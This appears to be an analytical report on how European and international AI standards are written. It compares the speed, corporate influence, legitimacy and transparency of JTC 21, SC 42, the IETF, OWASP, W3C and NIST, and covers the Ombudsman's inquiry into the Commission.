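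Yet the Commission told the same meeting that the main problem was a shortage of technical expertise. The two explanations are compatible, because a committee can have hundreds of people who want to comment but very few with the skill and free time to write. The secretariat noted in its slides that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before, and ETUC used its newsletter to appeal for more contributions to the standard on datasets.

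That is also the best evidence, though indirect, that unpaid work slowed JTC 21 down. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours its experts could spare or how much faster paid drafters would have been.

The need for legal precision caused more visible delays. The Commission requested "objectively verifiable criteria" where possible, so a draft that only gives good advice is not enough. In late 2025, Commission reviewers decided that the cybersecurity draft needed improvements before it could support the Act, and the drafters began a complete rewrite. The Commission also planned to check every requested draft before the public enquiry. This should prevent later rejections, but it adds a step for drafts that were already late.

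The request came too early, which made matters worse. The committee had to start from a proposal that lawmakers were still changing, and it did not get a request based on the final Act until eleven months after the Act was published.

The European Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, in February 2025, after the law was final (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). The first one came out on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the request, compared with 38 months for the AI Act (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). But each law's first standard came out almost exactly two years after the law was published. Two cases do not prove much, but they suggest that the work done in much of JTC 21's first year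 could not have produced a finished standard, however hard people worked.

The remaining cause is conflicting interests, which more technical knowledge does not resolve. CMS explains that companies usually agree on standards because they want their products to work together, as with video formats. Standards for the AI Act are instead meant to show compliance with the law. A strict test for bias would raise costs for software suppliers, while a lax one would leave job applicants with less protection.

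OWASP's first Top 10 took only three months, even though its subject was new, nearly 500 people joined and the contributors were unpaid. So novelty, size and unpaid work can't fully explain JTC 21's delays. OWASP did not have to match its text to a law, and no company faced a fine for ignoring the list. These two differences probably matter most, although a list of ten risks is also far less work than standards in ten areas.

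### Are volunteers faster?

NIST, a government agency, finished its framework in less than half the time that the IETF needs for a typical RFC, so the table does not divide neatly into fast volunteers and slow formal bodies. Nobody has to follow NIST's framework or OWASP's lists, so a company that dislikes a recommendation has little reason to spend a year fighting over the wording.

Volunteers work much more slowly when the text they are writing determines who will be worse off. The IETF's AIPREF group missed two deadlines while publishers and technology companies argued over control of web content. Kelley's rival draft progressed quickly, but it left out the disputed uses.

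The two routes can be compared more directly in cybersecurity, where OWASP has published version 1.0 of AISVS and JTC 21 has not finished prEN 18282. A company that wants to secure a system this year can already use AISVS. But if a regulator announced that AISVS would become compulsory, suppliers would have good reason to contest many of its requirements, and OWASP would probably need a slower process to handle their objections.

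Most RFCs have no legal effect but still take years, partly because two engineers who have never met must be able to build compatible software from the same document. The IETF makes up for the delay by publishing its drafts from the start. Browsers and servers were using drafts of TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web traffic, well before it became an RFC in 2018. JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, so most companies cannot prepare in the same way.

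### Does slowness buy stability?

Defenders of the formal process can reply that a standard should not change every year. A medical device company may need several years to design a product, test it and get it approved. If the required test changed halfway through, the company would have to repeat expensive work and could no longer compare its older results with its new ones. Long reviews also give countries and outside groups time to find mistakes before a text has legal force.

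This is a good argument for keeping a finished standard stable, but a weaker one for taking a long time over the first version. Companies have no stability while they wait. Smith describes how makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments because some of their cybersecurity duties had no harmonised standards until 2025. The AI Act's delay also hurts the public, since people who apply for jobs through high-risk software must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

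Standards that take a long time to write can also be out of date soon after they appear. SC 42 published its standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. An amendment to cover generative AI had passed its ballot by December 2025, but with comments still attached. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the first standard would arrive in early 2030.

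How much this matters depends on the document. EN 18286 covers responsibilities, records and procedures, which a company needs whatever kind of model it uses, so three years of work may stay useful for a long time. A list of attacks goes out of date much faster. Excessive agency, for example, climbed three places between the last two editions of OWASP's Top 10.

A formal standard could therefore require companies to test against current attacks and record the results, and leave the list of attacks to a group that can update it every year or two. This would keep the tests current without changing the standard. But that group could then add a test, and its cost, to every company's legal duties without a vote by any national body.

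## How companies and governments influence the text

The companies with the most to lose from a strict standard also employ many of the people who know how to write a good one. For example, JTC 21's standard on bias will affect how thoroughly a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to test for discrimination. The company's engineers probably know which tests give false alarms, and its managers would save money if the standard required fewer tests.

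### Seven ways to shape a draft

The most basic way to influence a standard is to pay someone to work on it. The fullest account of how this happens in AI is *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. The group interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards, several anonymously. An officer on one national committee said about twenty people follow the work but at most five do any writing. If the hiring-software company lends JTC 21 an engineer for two days a week, that engineer could easily become one of the five. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the trade union confederation, said attending the meetings and collecting members' feedback was a full-time job.

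Chairs, convenors and editors have more say than other experts, because they judge whether there is consensus and word the compromises. In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. JTC 21's public list of projects named an editor for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors worked for companies. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. Heads of delegation have to present the position their national body agreed on, but they can choose how. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that "you can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object".

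Companies gain goodwill and access by sponsoring standards bodies and their meetings. Microsoft co-hosted JTC 21's plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, and Amazon sponsored the November plenary in Turin. The IETF names Akamai, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Intel among its financial supporters. This support does not give sponsors a vote, and nobody has shown that it changed a clause in any standard.

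Membership fees help large companies mainly by keeping smaller ones out. A company usually has to pay its national standards body before it can join a delegation, which is trivial for Amazon but not for a ten-person start-up. W3C's fees vary by size and country, and in 2020 they ranged from about $2,000 a year for a small Indian company to $77,000 for a very large corporation. The IETF has no membership fee, and 43% of registrations for its 2025 meetings were remote, so taking part mostly takes time.

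A multinational can also join the national body in every country where it has an office. Interviewees said that some companies hire consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that a company in Google's position should send its best people to Germany and France first. This strategy is well suited to CEN's voting rules, because Germany and France need only one more country of Austria's size to block a standard that the Commission has requested.

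Whoever supplies the first draft of a standard sets the starting point for debate. Google put SPDY and QUIC, two protocols for faster web traffic, into use before bringing them to the IETF for standardisation, according to *Collaboration in the IETF* by Welzl, Oepen and colleagues. The draft can still change, and the IETF spent five years on QUIC and replaced Google's encryption with its own. In AI, the first draft often comes from SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Eight of the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by May 2025 were adopted from ISO/IEC, according to the list in ETUC's newsletter.

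Finally, a company can threaten not to implement a text, or release its own version. This works best with protocols, which are useless if the main browsers or crawlers do not support them. The four companies that backed their own signal for refusing AI training did not need the IETF's approval. The threat is weaker against a harmonised standard. The hiring-software company can ignore the bias standard, but it would lose the presumption of conformity and have to prove another way that it complies with the law.

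### When influence becomes capture

Some of this influence is necessary. The European Commission told the Ombudsman's inquiry that its own expert groups bar people with conflicts of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, AI providers could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its expertise.

Showing capture requires stronger evidence than a list of participants' employers. An investigator would have to trace a clause through successive drafts and show that companies proposed a change, that it weakened a protection the standard was meant to provide, and that the committee accepted it without a good answer to the objections. One such clause might be an honest mistake. If the same companies won such changes to many clauses, capture would be the best explanation. Costly requirements that the committee adopted over the companies' opposition would be evidence against capture.

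No one appears to have published a study of this kind on JTC 21, whose drafts are confidential, so much of the criticism is about what companies could do. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry involvement in standard-setting could dilute the constraints on AI agents. This is a reasonable worry, but it isn't a finding about any particular text.

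The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The companies were in a good position to succeed because a Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the project. The expert also objected to ISO/IEC's definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit.

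The companies lost on the main point when JTC 21 went through the text line by line and wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. According to ETUC, the national bodies also agreed in 2025 to adopt 42001 as a European standard, by 21 votes to none with five abstentions. But companies that follow it gain no presumption of conformity. This evidence suggests that the companies had a lot of influence over quality management but did not control it.

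They may still have gained from the argument, which delayed work on the standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate. Outsiders can't easily tell, because an engineer who sincerely preferred one worldwide standard would have made much the same argument.

### Two counts of the same committee

People disagree even about who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they were involved, or whom others described as involved, and found 143:

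| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. The last row is what remains after subtracting the groups that the study counted.

The committee's own questionnaire, which its inclusiveness group launched on 14 March 2025, had the opposite result. The European Commission says it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission does not say how many people answered. CEN-CENELEC put the results on an internal platform, and ETUC promised a summary in the next issue of its newsletter, but that issue did not include one.

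The two results could differ because the online search missed people. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Suppose there were exactly 200, and that all 29 people in the last row belong to the Commission's four groups. Then 65 of the 143 experts found were from outside industry, and at least 36 of the 57 missing experts, or 63%, would also have to be from outside industry to explain the difference. This is possible because consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias, which seems too confident.

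The questionnaire could also have undercounted people from industry if they were less likely to reply. Suppose 110 of the 200 experts worked for companies or consultancies and 90 did not. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second replied, the committee would have received 44 answers from industry and 54 from everyone else, so people outside industry would appear to be a 55% majority. Such a difference in response rates is plausible, because a trade unionist chairs the group that ran the survey and people who care about representation are more likely to fill in a form about it.

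The simplest explanation is that the two sides classed consultants differently. A self-employed consultant could truthfully tick "independent" on a questionnaire, but the online study counts consultants with the companies. If the 29 others all belong to the Commission's four groups, only seven of the 24 consultants would need to have called themselves independent to turn 45% into a majority. If some of the 29 work for trade associations, the number would be higher.

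This is probably the largest part of the gap, because it requires the fewest people to change sides. It also makes the Commission's figure less reassuring, since a consultant who works for Microsoft is not independent in the relevant sense. The Commission should publish the number of replies and its definition of "independent". This would not reveal anyone's identity.

The Commission's earlier view was closer to the campaigners' figure. In January 2025, before the questionnaire, it acknowledged that "the industry still represents the majority of participants" and described this as a normal feature of technical standards. The few national committees that publish their membership are similar, with industry holding more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Two of the 89 members of the British committee come from civil society. The membership of these committees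 matters more than a count of drafters, because the committees decide how each country votes.

Still, industry is not a single interest. More than half of the 54 company representatives came from European firms, most of which seemed to have just one person there. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US companies, as many as the study found in civil society. The figures support the claim that business people outnumber everyone else, but not that a few American companies do. If those companies dominate, they do so through hours worked, editorships and consultants, which the count does not measure.

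### Grants for consumers, workers and small firms

The EU pays four organisations to represent people whom standards committees tend to leave out. According to the European Commission, the average yearly grants are:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
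| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million, but it covers standards on many subjects, from toys to cement. ETUC's share would pay for only a handful of full-time staff to work on all of them. ANEC still has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

The grants let recipients take part in discussions but not vote. ANEC has tried to fix this with money from a private foundation, the European AI & Society Fund. In February 2025, ANEC set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and is training them to join their national AI committees, according to ETUC. This is a sensible use of a small budget because those committees decide the votes.

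Small firms have a different complaint. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, report from interviews that participation and influence in the committees are unbalanced and that complying with harmonised standards costs a significant amount each year. They warn that the standards could keep start-ups out of the market. They also found that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. The hiring-software company will have about four months if CEN and CENELEC finish the risk-management standard at the pace of EN 18286.

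Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI association, and Jäck works for an institute linked to a venture capital firm. Both have an interest in how regulators treat start-ups, but university researchers Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*. They write that most participation comes from large multinationals with teams of experienced experts, and that adopting texts from SC 42 may further dilute the influence of weaker European groups. However, they rely on earlier research on standards in general, not a count of who takes part in JTC 21.

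Some remedies are more radical than grants. ISO organised the work on ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, around six stakeholder groups, an example that ETUC's *Annex to public questionnaire on 1025/2012* (2024) cites. That work took from 2003 to 2010, which would be far too slow for the AI Act. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that Karen Yeung, a law professor, and a co-author want the European Commission to take charge of politically contested digital standards itself, which would give the work to an institution with a public mandate. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning at that stage to write its own specifications for the AI Act, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

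### Volunteers have employers too

The IETF is at least as corporate as JTC 21 by the measures that JTC 21's critics use. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) examined the employers of RFC authors in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*. In 2020 about 12% of authors worked for Cisco, which had been the largest employer every year since 2001. Huawei employed 7.1% and Google 3.8%. Academics made up 13.6% and consultants 2%, and most of the remaining 84% or so came from industry. About a fifth of authors gave no affiliation.

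Authorship also became more concentrated. The ten largest affiliations had 35.4% of authors in 2020, up from 25.6% in 2001. But the list of companies changed a lot, as Huawei and Google rose and Microsoft fell to 0.7%. *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) later found that concentration across all forms of participation was very roughly stable, though it could identify an employer for only 41% of participants.

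Participants as a whole seem less likely than authors to come from business. In the IETF's 2025 survey, 53% said they came from business, 22% from academia, 9% from civil society and 8% from government. Open mailing lists do not seem to attract a larger share of civil society than JTC 21 does, at least by the campaigners' count. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a small core dominates discussion on the lists and that most participants have little effect on it.

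Companies also employ the IETF's leaders. The Register (2020) reported a complaint that the IETF was serving "the interests of a single vendor", and noted that Alissa Cooper, its chair at the time, was a fellow at Cisco. The IETF's advantage is that it publishes authors' affiliations and lets anyone read the drafts and emails to see whether a company's objection changed the text.

OWASP depends partly on security companies. Steve Wilson started the LLM Top 10 while he was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells application security software, and later moved to Exabeam, another security company. Sponsors and corporate supporters provide about half of OWASP's income, and many of them sell security products. Such companies gain when customers worry more about attacks, whereas companies that build AI systems gain from mild requirements. OWASP is therefore probably biased towards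 including too many threats and controls.

Some of the practitioners whose votes put prompt injection first in the Top 10 also sell protection against it. This is a conflict of interest, but not quite capture, because the Top 10 doesn't constrain security vendors. The voters may well be right about prompt injection, but the conflict can still mislead readers.

The available figures for the six bodies measure such different things that they cannot support a ranking:

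| Body | Best available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 84 corporate supporters | Does not count contributors' employers |
| IETF | 53% of participants from business | Survey with no stated response rate |
| W3C | 185 members took part in the 2017 vote below | Counts organisations, not the people who draft |
| SC 42 | Company staff edited six of seven listed standards | Very small sample |
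| JTC 21 | 55% from companies and consultancies, or under half | Online self-reports, or an unpublished survey |
| NIST | More than 240 organisations commented on its AI framework | Staff, not commenters, write the text |

### The copy-protection vote at W3C

The dispute over W3C's copy-protection standard, Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), comes closer to capture than anything documented at JTC 21. Services such as Netflix had relied on separate browser plug-ins, which were often insecure. In 2012, employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed EME, which relies instead on a locked module in the browser. They also edited the standard's text.

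The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined W3C in 2013 to oppose Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). It later offered a compromise under which W3C could publish EME if members promised not to sue people who broke the copy protection for legitimate reasons, such as finding security flaws. US law lets companies sue over broken copy protection even when nobody has copied a film. The members could not agree on the promise. In July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee overruled the objections and approved EME, and W3C only recommended that companies not sue researchers.

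The EFF then forced a membership vote and lost 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 65% voted with the winning side, which was enough at W3C. The same result among countries on an ISO committee would have failed both of ISO's tests, because support was just under two-thirds and 35% were against. The EFF resigned on 18 September 2017, the day W3C announced the result.

The standard helped established browsers more than new ones. A browser needs a licensed module to play most protected video. In 2019 Google refused to license its module, Widevine, to Samuel Maddock, who was building an open-source browser and had waited four months for an answer.

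W3C's approval of EME has several marks of capture. The companies wrote the text and defeated a safeguard that would have limited their legal power. But Berners-Lee had a serious argument for approving it. The main browsers already supported EME and would have kept it even if W3C had rejected it, with less outside scrutiny of privacy and accessibility. A volunteer community that tried to impose a costly safety test on AI developers would have the same problem, unless a law or a large customer required the test.

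### Political direction at NIST

Governments can influence standards by choosing who writes them. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards, reportedly because US and Chinese companies had gained a dominant position there, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The US government can go further because NIST is part of the Department of Commerce.

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, NIST sent its outside research partners a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and prioritized reducing "ideological bias", according to *Wired*. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

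CAISI continued testing AI models. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, evaluate foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. Security experts could defend much of this agenda on its merits, but Lutnick's order also made one agency responsible for both measuring AI systems and promoting the American AI industry.

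NIST was slower to act on the AI Action Plan's call to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, and had not replaced the 2023 text by early 2026. Its new work was on measurement and security, including the draft on benchmarks and a request for comments on securing AI agents. In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents to support industry-led standards and strengthen the American position in international bodies. American delegates may therefore bring the administration's priorities to SC 42, where other countries can outvote them.

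This is political direction rather than capture, because an elected government is entitled to set its agency's priorities and voters can remove that government. It would be capture if AI developers had dictated the changes to avoid constraints, but the topics the plan wanted removed, such as climate change and diversity, are mostly ones that divide American political parties. The practical risk is that the guidance becomes unstable. A company that built its hiring-software tests around the 2023 framework's guidance on harmful bias could find that NIST no longer recommends some of those tests, even though the software hasn't changed and still rejects the same people.

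## Openness, accountability and the right to set public rules

Even if no company had captured JTC 21, people could still ask what entitles its experts to write rules for everyone else. Suppose software that follows the committee's bias standard rejects a 58-year-old's job application. The applicant did not choose the experts, could not read their working drafts and may never learn that the standard exists.

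Political scientists distinguish three reasons why the applicant might accept such a rule anyway. Input legitimacy comes from having a say, directly or through a representative. Output legitimacy comes from results that serve the people affected, which here means less discrimination. Fritz Scharpf introduced these two terms, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and visible procedure. Schmidt argued that a good procedure cannot make up for bad results or for shutting people out, but that a secretive or biased one can discredit even good results and broad participation.

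JTC 21 formally has input legitimacy because every member country has a vote, but the applicant's influence on that vote is very indirect. German voters elect a government, which recognised DIN, a private association, in a 1975 contract, and a DIN committee decides how Germany votes. At the IETF the applicant could write directly to the mailing list, but few job applicants would know what to write. OWASP's best claim is to output legitimacy, since its lists are free, current and widely used, but nobody seems to have measured how many attacks they prevent.

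### The World Trade Organization's six principles

In 2000 a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on six principles for international standards:

- Transparency: the body announces its work early, leaves time for comments and publishes the results.
- Openness: relevant bodies from every WTO member can take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the procedure favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
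- Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet real needs, keep up with technology and do not distort competition.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
- Development: the body helps developing countries to take part.

WTO rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, but do not list the bodies that may write those standards. The principles help determine which bodies qualify. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body used them in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. It found that the group behind one set of rules was not an international standards body because countries could join only by invitation.

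JTC 21 is a European committee, so not all the principles fit it. But the European Commission points out that its 2003 cooperation guidelines with CEN, CENELEC and ETSI repeat the first two principles.

| Principle | OWASP | IETF | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Mostly passes: free texts and public drafts, but no fixed comment period | Passes: public drafts, emails and minutes | Partly passes: public work programme and enquiry, but closed working drafts and minutes |
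| Openness | Passes for individuals | Passes for individuals | Fails outside Europe |
| Impartiality and consensus | Fails: project leaders decide and need not answer objections | Mostly passes, but relies on the chairs' judgement | Passes on paper; the 2025 shortcuts weakened it |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Passes on speed; weaker on measurement | Passes for protocols; AIPREF has no standard yet | Fails on timing; too early to judge the results |
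| Coherence | Partly passes: its own AI documents overlap | Mostly passes | Mostly passes: it must first look for international work to use |
| Development | Partly passes: free texts, but little help with taking part | Partly passes: fee waivers for remote participants | Fails: no vote for developing countries |

The two volunteer communities, OWASP and the IETF, meet the openness principle only if being open to individuals is enough. Read literally, the principle is about national bodies, and neither community has seats for them. The United States has long argued that any organisation that follows the principles can write international standards, while EU law recognises only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. The American reading seems more sensible because an engineer in Nairobi can join an IETF working group without anyone's permission. Kenya's national standards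 body can't vote in JTC 21, even though a Kenyan software company may need to follow the committee's standards to sell in Europe.

People who are allowed to join a standards body may still be unable to take part. In about forty years, for example, the IETF has held only one of its main meetings in South America, in Buenos Aires in 2016, and none in Africa.

### Two rulings on finished standards

The European legal argument began with a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. Its floors and walls cracked because the crushed stone underneath contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water. The builder, James Elliott Construction, spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt. The case depended partly on an Irish standard for crushed stone, the national version of a harmonised European standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of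 Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret such a standard.

In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. A private organisation had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and given the result legal effect. The standard remained voluntary, and the Court also held that the presumption attached to it did not decide whether the stone in dispute was good enough under Irish sales law.

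If a standard is part of the law, it is hard to justify charging people to read it. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It held that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

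In February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. It had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act, but it cited EN 18286 in October. By the Commission's reasoning, anyone can now ask it for a copy of that standard, although resellers still charge for the text.

The Court's ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, so a right to read EN 18286 does not include a right to republish it. The ruling also does not cover ISO/IEC 42001 or the 42119 series on testing, because the Commission has not given those texts legal effect under the Act, so a small company that wants to use them still has to buy them.

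### Drafts, minutes and names

*James Elliott* concerned who may interpret a finished standard, and *Public.Resource.Org* concerned access to four standards. Neither case was about how experts arrive at a text. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho made this point to the Commission in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

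The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited. It concludes that it must refuse access to drafts and supporting papers, because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The first claim is a fair reading of the ruling, but whether disclosure would cause commercial harm depends on the document. Companies might use a near-final draft instead of buying the standard, which could reduce sales for CEN-CENELEC's members, but releasing an attendance list would not affect sales.

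People who want the drafts made public can compare them to legislation. In *De Capitani* (2018), the General Court held that the European Parliament had wrongly withheld tables from ongoing closed negotiations on EU laws. A court could reject the comparison because a harmonised standard implements legislation but is not itself legislation. Still, openness matters in both cases mainly because people can only influence a rule before it is final. JTC 21 holds a public enquiry, but only after its experts have made most of the choices.

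### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that counted JTC 21's members, tried to see the committee's records before it complained. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that the membership list and minutes were on CEN-CENELEC's online platform. The Commission said that it could not share them widely because of data protection and copyright, but that anyone could apply to take part through a national body and see them that way.

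In May the group sent the Commission a legal paper it had commissioned, which argued that EU principles on transparency and participation apply to standard-setting. It also formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman cannot investigate CEN or CENELEC, which are private, and cannot force the Commission to do anything.

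The Commission replied on 28 August that the department in charge of AI did not hold documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly. However, the Commission later said that five officials in one AI Office unit could log in to the committee's folders. It is debatable whether an institution "holds" a file that its staff can read on someone else's website. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of the refusal, so nobody tested this question.

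Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The European Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions and a request to inspect documents, including a list of the members' names and affiliations. Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

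The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 and gave some ground on responsibility. It accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the finished texts, but maintained that the technical content was up to the standards bodies. It gave less ground on the campaigners' four demands:

| Demand | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
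| Make consultants declare their interests and name their clients | No specific answer |
| Publish minutes and working documents | They are not part of EU law, and disclosure would harm commercial interests |
| Balance the interests better | Grants, regular reports and a survey in which industry was a minority |

CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also binds experts to confidentiality. They may not reveal who said something in a meeting, or whom that person works for, unless the official minutes include it or the person agrees. An expert who told a journalist which company had opposed a clause would usually break the code. People may concede a point more easily if their employer will not read about it, but the rule also prevents outsiders from checking whether one company keeps getting its way.

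### Why the Commission rejected its own rules

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to have rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws and policies. The Commission called those rules unsuitable because their ban on conflicts of interest would keep AI providers out of JTC 21.

This is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but not to keep them secret. The campaigners' four demands would not have excluded anyone. A Microsoft engineer could still have edited a draft after publicly disclosing their employer, and a consultant could still have attended after naming a client. The Commission said only that the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed.

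The Commission's answer also covers only part of its system. Under its 2016 rules, people who join an expert group in a personal capacity must be independent. Companies and associations can join openly as organisations if they sign the EU's register of lobbyists. JTC 21 could do the same without losing any of its current AI providers.

Expert groups are an imperfect model, though. In a separate inquiry, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission should publish its internal guidelines on them. The Ombudsman also wanted minutes to list any documents the Commission had withheld, so that people would know which ones to request.

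### No maladministration, but more transparency

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken "concrete steps" to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more.

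The European Ombudsman found in the Commission's favour but encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions for doing so. The headline of her news release two days later was about this request, not the finding. Both sides could therefore claim a partial victory. The finding concerns only the Commission's conduct, so it does not mean that JTC 21 is open enough.

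The Commission can act on the suggestions in several ways. It already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society. Its request for AI standards expires in February 2027, and if it extends the request, it could also require them to publish agendas and affiliations. It could attach similar conditions to its grants to them. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but they would risk losing work and money.

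A change in the law would be more reliable. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, as Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. The aims include faster work and more representation for smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Neither change would make the minutes public by itself, but the European Parliament and member states can amend the proposal while they negotiate it.

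### What public archives can and cannot do

The IETF already publishes its minutes and working documents, as the campaigners want JTC 21 to do. Anyone can follow the IETF's AI Preferences dispute through the drafts, emails and chairs' decisions. Outsiders following JTC 21 have to rely mainly on its website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In the newsletter, ETUC explains that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

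The IETF's and OWASP's finished texts are also free, which helps their quality, because people can only report mistakes in documents they can read.

OWASP's records are less complete than the IETF's. GitHub preserves changes to OWASP's drafts, but volunteers also discuss their work on Slack, a chat service that does not provide a permanent public record. Neither community requires participants to disclose their employers or clients. A consultant paid by a search company can argue against a publisher on an IETF list without mentioning the payment, so the IETF would also fail the campaigners' test on this point.

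Keeping a public archive doesn't give volunteers a mandate to set public rules. No electorate or government chose the few hundred people who wrote OWASP's list of AI risks. That hardly matters while companies are free to ignore the list, because those that use it have judged it useful, but it matters a great deal to people who have to live with the list as a rule once a regulator adopts it.

The archive is also less accessible than it looks, because the IETF works in English and reading a year of technical email takes specialist knowledge and a lot of time. National bodies have an advantage on language, since a Polish trade unionist can discuss a European draft in Polish with other Polish experts. The national body can then take the point to JTC 21.

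People with a grievance against a volunteer community have little recourse outside it. OWASP does not hear technical appeals, and IETF appeals are decided within the IETF and the Internet Society. By contrast, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. Of the six bodies, only NIST is a public authority that must answer freedom-of-information requests.

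### Should a standard decide what is fair?

Some critics think no standards body, however open, should make certain choices. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that EU law should rule out standards in some areas, such as defining ethical values or fundamental rights. BEUC also wants laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation.

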